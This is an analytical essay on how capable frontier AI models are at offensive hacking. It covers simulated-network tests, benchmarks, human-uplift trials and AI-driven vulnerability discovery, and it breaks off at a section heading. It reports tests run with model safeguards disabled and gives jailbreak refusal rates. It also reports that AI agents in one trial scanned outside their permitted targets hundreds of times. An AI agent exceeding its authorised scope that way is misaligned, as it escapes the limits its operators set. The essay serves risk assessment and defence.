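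Twelve successes in twelve runs are much stronger evidence than three in ten, because a system with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all twelve less than one time in twenty. The cost of $168 would pay for less than two hours of an exploit developer's time at the RAND study's rate. Both the money and the time fit within RAND's OC1 level, which describes an operation by one person with several days and $1,000.

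The agents also did work that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Some of this work drew on cryptography and operating system internals. Under the older capability tiers, only well-funded teams were expected to have such expertise, but finding a way into one test network does not show that an agent can do everything such a team can.

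AISI listed many caveats, which don't all bias the results in the same direction. The most awkward is an error in the range's router that let the agents reach protected internal services directly, when they should have had to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. The test therefore provides strong evidence of what these models can do from a foothold inside a hardened network, but much weaker evidence of whether they can get in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the error alone did not make the problem easy.

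AISI also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well with the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both helped the attacker. The network's small size and tidiness may have made the attack harder. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive and no forgotten old systems, both of which many intruders rely on. It also ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services to manage logins. The test did not measure how the models would deal with those services.

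No security team watched the network. At a large bank, analysts might have noticed the agent's experiments and cut it off within the first hour. The pump company has no security team, so the test is more realistic without one for businesses like it. The company's network is surely also easier to attack than Zero Energy.

AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get around a model's safety rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker could still get some requests through, but a 15-hour intrusion takes a long series of them, and OpenAI restricts and monitors accounts it considers high-risk. The $168 also covers only the model's tokens, not an attacker's other costs.

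### Real products and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical", and it gave the model that rating at launch.

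AISI said that the Zero Energy result supports the "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The result is mainly relevant to the second route, since the agents were given a goal and worked out how to reach it themselves. How closely it matches that route depends on what counts as a hardened target. Zero Energy was hardened by the standards of company networks, but it had no active defenders, and the setup error meant the agents did not have to get through the outer layer.

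Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, which bears on the first route, tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
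| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The labels are Irregular's predictions of difficulty, and the lower three were poor predictors of the models' results. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Difficulty for people may be a poor guide to difficulty for models, as AISI also noticed with its timed tasks. The Elite level does seem to be a barrier, since neither model solved any Elite challenges.

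Irregular describes three of the zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found, all of which are being disclosed to the makers. One, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it. Another affected a common browser, but Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer, so a real attack would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox. The third, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

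Irregular concludes that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This seems inconsistent with the model reaching "Critical" by the first route, which requires exploits of all severities in many hardened systems. The evidence for the second route is stronger. Irregular did not include GPT-6.2 Astra in these tests. That model needed well under half the time and money of its predecessor on Zero Energy, so the Elite result may not last.

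Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* comes closer to testing persistence. Its scenarios have several phases and branching paths, and an agent has to recover from its own errors. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Agents that can recover from their mistakes make better use of a large token budget, which probably explains much of why the newer models benefit from long runs.

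### How far behind open-weight models are

Safeguards matter less once anyone can download a comparable model. Users can remove the safety training from an open-weight model, and its developer cannot monitor them or take the model back. AISI therefore measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones, which run only on their developers' systems.

Open-weight models now lag the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on AISI's narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats results on simulated networks as weaker evidence because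 it has so few of these networks, but one would expect a cheaper imitation to fall short on long attacks.

Open-weight models were much cheaper to run. On the tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a 45-fold difference. A full-length run of The Last Ones with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, but the model did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking. A low price doesn't help an attacker who needs to complete the whole chain if the model's attempts always stall partway.

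Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lagged further behind closed models on some tests than on others. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. Its average of 17 steps was close to that of Opus 4.6, then about five months old. Yet the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found it significantly worse than the newest closed models at developing exploits. Kimi K3 also had no verified successes on FrontierCyber, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

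If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps, and Kimi K3's failure on FrontierCyber is a reason to expect a longer wait for the hardest skills. Even a year would leave little time for companies that take months to replace old equipment.

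### Staying hidden

None of these tests asked an agent to remain in a network undetected for months, as the SolarWinds intruders did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours. In the espionage cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the intruders went undetected for a median of 122 days, about 190 times as long. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* estimates that a full offensive operation takes weeks or months of an expert's effort.

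The little evidence on stealth suggests slower progress. Irregular has a separate set of 22 short challenges in simulated network attacks, vulnerability research and evasion. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in the first two areas but 52% in evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51%. With so few challenges this could be chance, but it is odd that a model that improved so much elsewhere barely improved here. An agent that takes over a network overnight may not need to hide for long if its owner wants a ransom, but it could be a liability for a spy, who needs to stay undetected for longer.

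Testing stealth properly requires people who are trying to catch the agent. Sperisen and colleagues argue that such tests are now necessary, but they are much more complex and expensive to build, and the results depend on how good the defenders are. A test of long-term stealth would also have to run for months, and the developer would probably have released a stronger model by then.

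## Trials that measure AI against, or alongside, human hackers

Tests on simulated networks measure what an AI agent can do by itself, but not how much an attacker gains by using one, which also depends on what the attacker could already do. Researchers call this gain uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than with other available tools. An agent that solves 40% of a set of tasks gives no uplift to an expert who could already solve all of them. It may also do little for a beginner who can't set it up or who gives up when it gets stuck. But someone who corrects the agent at the right moment may get further with it than either would alone.

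### How to measure uplift

Nobody can attempt the same task for the first time twice, so researchers have to compare groups. They recruit people of known skill and assign them at random to work with or without AI, on the same tasks and with the same time limit. Both groups need web search and the usual hacking tools, or the trial will credit AI with help that a search engine could have given. For people at a given skill level,

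uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than those who don't.

Task difficulty also affects the result. If 90% of experts can complete a task unaided, AI can add at most 10 percentage points to their success rate. A trial with easy tasks can therefore make AI look most useful to novices simply because the experts had little room to improve. If a task is too hard for anyone, even with AI, the measured uplift is zero.

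### AI agents against people

Contests between AI agents and people are easier to run than uplift trials. In a capture-the-flag competition, contestants must break something in each challenge to get a hidden piece of text. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two such competitions that their organisation, Palisade Research, opened to AI agents in March 2025.

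In the first competition, four of the seven agents each solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best agent came 20th out of 403 registered teams. That put it in the top 5% of all teams, but only the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. One contestant spent 17 hours adapting existing software and solved as many challenges as a start-up that had spent about 500 hours building its agent. However, the organisers had made the competition easier for the agents by including only codebreaking and reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without its source code), which the agents could do without contacting another machine.

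The second competition had 8,129 human teams and 62 challenges, which were more varied than those in the first. The best agent solved 20 challenges and came 859th, roughly in the top 10%. One of Palisade's agents had solved 19 of 20 challenges the week before but solved only five this time. Its software could not properly interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Petrov and Volkov estimated that AI could solve half of the challenges that took a typical contestant about an hour.

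In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with penetration testers, people whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Both worked on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities and counted up to ten hours of each person's work. They gave the same job to six existing agents and to their own system, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises a changing team of others and a separate module checks their findings.

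Each valid finding earned points for its severity and its technical complexity. Contestants who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost some complexity points.

| Contestant | Valid reports | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
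| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, beating nine of the ten professionals, and cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional at $60. Lin and colleagues emphasise that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, but that figure is for the version that used only GPT-5, which finished in the middle of the field and got nearly half of its reports wrong. If each professional worked ten hours at $60, a valid report from a professional cost about $87, compared with $66 from the better version of ARTEMIS and $30 from the cheaper one. The ARTEMIS figures exclude the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them.

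The false reports included successful logins that had never happened, because ARTEMIS misread a redirect to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, because it was bad at using graphical interfaces. But it broke into an old server that people had given up on when their browsers could not load the page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found all of them, so its main weakness seems to have been noticing flaws rather than exploiting them.

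Ten people and one run of each version are too few for a reliable ranking. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The models dated from 2025, and the study did not measure how much better the professionals would have done with ARTEMIS's help.

### Trials with and without AI

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) compares novices and experts most directly, although it covers only reverse engineering. The researchers gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs of similar difficulty. Each person had AI help with one of them, chosen at random. Graders scored their written explanations from 0 to 8, and the researchers divided each score by the time taken.

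Novices understood the programs about 98% faster with AI, which brought them close to the experts' rate. Experts gained little, and AI sometimes misled them about where the vulnerabilities were. The size of the novices' gain is uncertain because Basque and colleagues give their unaided rate as 0.04 points a minute in one place and 0.06 in another. The available models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old. Participants could read the programs but not run them.

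The largest randomised trial, which AISI commissioned from RAND, covered whole attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of tasks that involved moving through networks, exploiting operating systems and finding vulnerabilities. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical training, but none were expert attackers. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

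On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, participants with AI were faster than those without it, by a factor of 2.2 for novices and 1.4 for technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences were generally not statistically significant.

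The trial was too small to rule out an effect of AI. If half of the participants were novices, there were about 39 novices in each group. With success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 22 points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a real gain of 18 points. Detecting such a gain four times out of five would take about 120 novices in each group. The difference between the novices' 18-point gain and the technical participants' 5-point gain is even less certain.

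The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Refusals held them back. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-ups.

Within months, Sperisen and colleagues reran these challenges and found that AI agents could solve all of them. The researchers did not recruit new novices and give half of them the agent, so this was not an uplift trial. Still, a person had to step in only when a process got stuck. When a task needs so little from the user, an agent's solo score is a good guide to what a novice could do with it. The novice would still have to install the software, which some people may find daunting.

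### When people and agents work together

A later trial found a much larger effect. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by penetration testing experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code, an agent program, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to find as many weaknesses as they could in identical copies of a test network.

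| Result | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The extra model use cost about 5% of what the researchers paid the participants, or roughly $7.50 each. Still, someone working without AI got the highest individual score, 158.

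This trial also shows why the score of an agent working alone can mislead. The agent alone scored higher than the average person using it, but it never got past the outermost machines. It kept finding flaws in one application, none of which got it into the internal network. One participant, whose agent had stalled on the same application, told it to try another, and that got them inside. For an intruder who needs to reach the backups, getting into the internal network matters more than finding many flaws in the company's website.

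Persistence still depended partly on the person. When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one participant told it to keep looking, and it eventually got in. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that at a live event, poor instructions and missing context from the human players often limited results more than the model's reasoning did.

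Using the same model made people attack in similar ways. Of the 13 people with AI who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same application. Two people without AI got in through a network gateway, which nobody with AI managed to do. A defender who fixed that application would have blocked most of the successful AI-assisted attacks, at least until the agents found another way in.

The 20 people with AI made 505 attempts to go outside the permitted targets, compared with eight by the others, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505. Criminals don't have permission to attack any target, so breaking this rule wouldn't matter to them. But an agent that scans networks it wasn't asked to scan could still get them caught, because it creates more activity for defenders to notice.

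AI users also submitted more reports that the experts rejected, but their rejection rate was not much higher. The experts rejected 25.5% of the AI group's reports, and the published totals imply a rate of about 19% for the other group.

Yu and colleagues tested one network and one model, so the size of the effect may not carry over elsewhere. It is also hard to say why their result was so much stronger than RAND's, because the studies differed in several ways. Their participants had penetration-testing experience and used a newer model that could act on its own, whereas RAND's participants used chatbots. Yu and colleagues also chose a model that rarely refused security work.

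### Who gains most

Reports on one hacking competition disagree about which teams AI helped most. Hack The Box, a company that runs such competitions, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams at NeuroGrid, a three-day event. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the same data show sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones.

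NeuroGrid can't show whether novices or experts gain more from AI, because teams chose whether to use it. Ranking teams by their results also doesn't separate their original skill from the help they got from AI. The two controlled comparisons by skill level, from Basque and Aguirre, suggest larger gains for novices, but only Basque's result was statistically significant. Neither tested whether AI helps experts with problems they can't solve without it, which is where experts have the most to gain.

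Experts may do more of the additional damage even if AI improves novices' results by a larger factor. Suppose 10,000 novices each attempt one attack a year, and AI raises their success rate fivefold, from 1% to 5%. That adds 400 successful attacks a year. If 200 experts each succeed ten times a year and AI doubles their output, that adds 2,000.

When AI helps novices, it creates attackers whom nobody was watching, possibly including the apparent novice behind intrusions at South Korean banks. Many of them won't know how to turn access into money. Experts already know how to choose victims, stay hidden and collect a ransom, so when AI saves them time, they can attack more victims or harder ones.

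AI may also affect how many novices become experts. CyLab Security Academy (2026), which runs student hacking competitions, found that newcomers now arrive better prepared than earlier groups. But students who returned after AI tools became widespread improved at nearly half the rate of those who returned before. The academy did not assign anyone to use AI, and students who start at a higher level have less room to improve. If the slowdown does reflect weaker learning, AI could increase the number of capable attackers today but leave fewer attackers and defenders who can work without it.

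Experts are also scarce because they specialise, and teams may be using AI to supply skills their members lack. According to Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team*, two teams solved every challenge in its annual business competition in 2024, three did in 2025 and 15 did in 2026. The number and mix of challenges changed each year, so the increase is only weak evidence that AI helped.

### Trials fall behind the models

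RAND published its trial in May 2026, four months after the last participant finished and a month after newer agents could do all the tasks. None of the three controlled trials used a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. But even that model failed most of Irregular's Medium and Hard challenges, so many tasks remain on which a trial could measure what a skilled person adds.

Developers could run such trials before releasing a model. Anthropic has done so for biology, and its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes two uplift trials. For hacking, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports four automated benchmarks of capability but no trial with human participants.

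## How AI changes the supply of known vulnerabilities

Before an attacker can use a new flaw, someone has to find it, which typically took an expert about a month according to the RAND study's interviews. AI systems now do this work for anyone who can pay for the tokens, including the software's maintainers. How much this helps attackers depends on whether the flaws run out and how much work remains after someone finds one.

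### How an AI system searches code

To find flaws, software makers used to rely on experts who read code, which is slow, and on fuzzers, which feed a program millions of random inputs and detect crashes. Fuzzers are fast but tend to miss flaws that occur only under an unlikely combination of conditions.

An AI agent can both read a program's code and run it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses agents this way. The agent works on an isolated machine that holds the program and its source code. It first ranks the files by how likely they are to contain a serious flaw, placing code that handles data from the internet above a list of constants, for example. Many copies of the agent then take one file each, so that they don't all find the same flaw. When a copy suspects a flaw in its file, it runs the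 program to see whether it misbehaves as predicted. If the prediction fails, the agent revises its suspicion or gives up. Otherwise, it writes a report with a demonstration, and another agent judges whether the flaw is real and important enough to pass on.

Running a program to test a reported flaw rules out most false alarms. Many serious flaws make a program access memory that it shouldn't, and a standard checking tool detects this almost perfectly. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, every one was real. Logic flaws are harder to confirm. If a login page lets in the wrong people, the program does nothing a checking tool would flag, so someone has to judge what the page was supposed to do.

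The browser-extension test and the RAND data suggested that false alarms and failed searches account for much of the work of finding flaws. An agent that discards its own bad ideas removes much of that work. It will also search code that experts skip because they assume someone has already checked it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that everyone had overlooked for 17 years. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

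### What a search costs

The US defence research agency DARPA ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, calls it the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems that find and fix flaws. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

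DARPA also reports these results as 86% found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. Those percentages fit the 63 challenges counted in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, while the presentation counts 70, which gives 77% and 61%. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for them.

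DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task. That figure understates the cost of finding a flaw, because it counts each team's successes separately and includes patches as well as discoveries. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws. Seven teams were searching the same code, though, so one team working alone would probably have paid less per flaw. The finalists kept working after the contest for a share of $1.4 million in bonus prizes, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

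Google announced in 2024 that its Big Sleep agent had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the affected version was released. In July 2025, Google said Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw that only attackers had known about and that they were preparing to use. The next month, Google listed the agent's first 20 reported flaws in open-source software.

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, gives a better idea of the cost of a whole search. About 1,000 runs of Mythos Preview cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. At the RAND study's rate, a month of an expert's searching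 costs about $17,500, so Anthropic got dozens of findings for roughly the price of one human search. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the RAND study covered flaws that someone had turned into working exploits, and most of the OpenBSD findings were presumably less useful.

The price of finding a vulnerability with AI has kept falling. The security company Xint had seven generally available models look for the same critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The flaw was not in the models' training data. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the best of the earlier models ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a newer model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

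Xint sells AI vulnerability discovery, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The experiment also covers only one flaw, which Xint already knew existed. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw also has to pay for the searches that find nothing, as Anthropic did with OpenBSD. The tenfold fall in cost over two months is more informative than the $4 figure, although one flaw can't establish a general rate.

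### What Project Glasswing has found

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. After about a month, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed at least 129,000 verified flaws from the project between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of these were high or critical. Anthropic based its figures on a survey of only some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

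Outsiders can't check most of this. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco may fix flaws in their own products without telling anyone, so outsiders can see only the open-source part. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard for that part, and it showed these totals on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
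| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

The stages don't fully overlap, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review. But work clearly piles up in human review, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step, and in reporting, where Anthropic hasn't yet had the capacity to report many of the flaws its reviewers have confirmed.

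Of the reviewed findings, 94.2% were real, but not all of these were worth fixing. The figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer will probably leave alone, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the affected code.

The most persistent critic has been Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, or about 0.5% of the year's entries. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. Garrity also looks at curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers received reports from a scanning service that Anthropic launched in October. Of 34 published reports, the maintainers decided that 19 did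 not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones, and they had yet to assess the other nine. They therefore accepted only about a quarter of the reports they had assessed. These reports had not gone through outside review, and curl is probably a hard case because so many people have already searched it for vulnerabilities.

The model also overrates severity. In April, hired experts agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of 198 cases, but by May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that it rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for only 62%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. A fair rule of thumb is to discount the model's count of serious open-source flaws by a third to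 a half, which still leaves thousands.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier disputes the common belief that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, and criticizes Anthropic for asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. He has a point about the 129,000 figure. But whether Mythos leads matters little here, because if several models can find flaws this well, more attackers will have access to one.

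The small number of exploited flaws is weaker evidence against the project than it looks. Attackers are not known to use most catalogued flaws, and a defender who finds flaws before attackers do should expect to see few attacks. The number does show that Anthropic's discoveries have not so far led to a wave of known attacks. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

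### More patches, and too few people to write them

Patch counts are better evidence that the flaws are worth fixing, because software makers chose to fix them. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Microsoft told customers to expect its monthly patch totals to keep growing for some time, and Oracle reported finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

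Patch counts depend partly on how each software maker labels its fixes. Since 2024, the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have issued a CVE entry for almost any fix that might affect security, so the number of kernel entries can overstate the number of dangerous flaws.

Now that AI has made flaws easier to find, there are too few people to fix them. Companies that own their code have kept up much more easily than volunteers. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May, although many of those reports were only weeks old. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

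### Whether the flaws run out

Security researchers were arguing about the value of finding flaws long before AI could do it. In "Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?" (2005), Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, argued that publishing a flaw lets attackers use it against everyone who hasn't installed the patch, while an unpublished flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it independently. Publishing is therefore worthwhile only if attackers would probably have found the same flaw anyway, or if removing it leaves noticeably fewer to find. Rescorla examined the flaws reported in four operating systems and found no clear evidence that the supply was running out, even though most of the assumptions he chose favoured finding such evidence.

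In a later study of OpenBSD, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They found strong evidence that, over time, people reported fewer of the flaws that were already in the code when the study period began. The decline was slow, and the median lifetime of these flaws was at least 2.6 years. Twenty years later, Mythos Preview still found several dozen flaws in OpenBSD, so reports may have declined partly because the searchers of the time had already found the flaws they were able to find.

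In 2014, Bruce Schneier framed the value of fixing flaws in terms of their density. Fixing one usefully reduces the total if flaws are sparse, but if they are dense, the next attacker will find a different one. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but still favoured fixing them, because some are easier to find than others and two people searching at the same time often find the same one. That same year, security researcher Dan Geer proposed that the US government buy every vulnerability on the market at ten times the going price and publish them all. This would make rivals' stockpiles worthless if flaws were sparse, or even just numerous, but Geer accepted that the plan would fail if they were dense.

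AI has made the plan much cheaper to try, and early results partly support both men. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a thorough search can rid a program of flaws. It seems more likely that each model can find only the flaws within its ability, and that the next model finds more.

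But searchers are also finding the same flaws more often, as one would expect if the flaws within reach were sparse. The number of entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger rose from two in early September to about 1,670 in November, which is 23% of all entries. Garrity thinks that other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in the queue. His one example is an OpenSSL flaw that, according to VulnCheck, another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Some duplicates could instead be flaws that Anthropic's models found twice, or the result of a change in bookkeeping. Even if outsiders found only a quarter of the duplicates, those would make up about 6% of all entries, which is close to the annual rediscovery rate in the RAND study, and they accumulated much faster.

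### A worked example

The argument is easier to follow with numbers, all of them invented. A widely used product contains 1,000 flaws, and new code adds g = 100 a year. Defenders find and fix each flaw at a rate d = 0.1 a year, so a flaw lasts ten years on average, which is within the range that the RAND data suggest. Attackers find each flaw at a rate a = 0.02, since fewer of them are looking. Defenders then fix 100 flaws a year, exactly as many as new code adds, and the total stays the same. The attackers' hoard consists of the flaws they know about that nobody has fixed. In the long run,

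total flaws = g / d

attackers' hoard = a × g / (d × (a + d))

attackers' new finds per year = a × g / (a + d)

| Case | Total flaws | Attackers' hoard | Attackers' new finds per year | Average life of a hoarded flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 167 | 17 | 10 years |
| Both sides search and defenders fix ten times faster | 100 | 17 | 17 | 1 year |
| The same, but new code adds ten times as many flaws | 1,000 | 167 | 167 | 1 year |
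| Both sides search ten times faster, but defenders fix no faster | 1,000 | 667 | 67 | 10 years |

In the second case, the hoard shrinks by a factor of ten even though the attackers' tools have improved just as much. This is because fixing a flaw removes it for everyone, while an attacker who finds one leaves it there for defenders to find. If new code added no flaws, the original stock would halve every eight months at this speed, compared with every seven years before AI.

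But the attackers still find 17 new flaws a year, because their better tools exactly make up for the remaining flaws being rarer. Each flaw, though, stays useful for less time. An $80,000 exploit costs $8,000 a year if it lasts ten years, but the full $80,000 if it lasts only one. This is bad for an intelligence agency that keeps exploits in reserve, but makes little difference to a ransomware gang that would use the flaw within a week.

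The second case also takes several years to arrive. In the first year after both sides speed up, many old flaws remain, and the attackers find about 104 new ones. Carlini and colleagues similarly think AI will eventually favour defenders, as fuzzers did, but that attackers could benefit more in the short term.

Current conditions in open-source software look more like the last row. Users' protection depends on how fast flaws are fixed, and maintainers have patched 629 while Anthropic has a list of nearly 38,000 candidates. Attackers can't see that list, but anyone with a similar model could rebuild parts of it. Delays in installing patches lower the effective rate of fixing further. The third row is also plausible, because AI now writes a lot of new code, and it's unclear whether that code will contain fewer flaws than code written by people.

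The model treats all flaws as equally easy to find, so it probably overstates how quickly defenders can find and fix the flaws an attacker has stockpiled. Big Sleep's second SQLite discovery shows that defenders can do this. However, a careful intelligence agency could run the public AI models itself and keep only the flaws they miss, which would protect its stockpile until a better AI model came out. Attackers who rely on the same AI models as everyone else would lose their flaws fastest, because people who use the same AI model tend to find the same way in, as they did in the trial by Yu and colleagues.

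### From a flaw to an exploit to an intrusion

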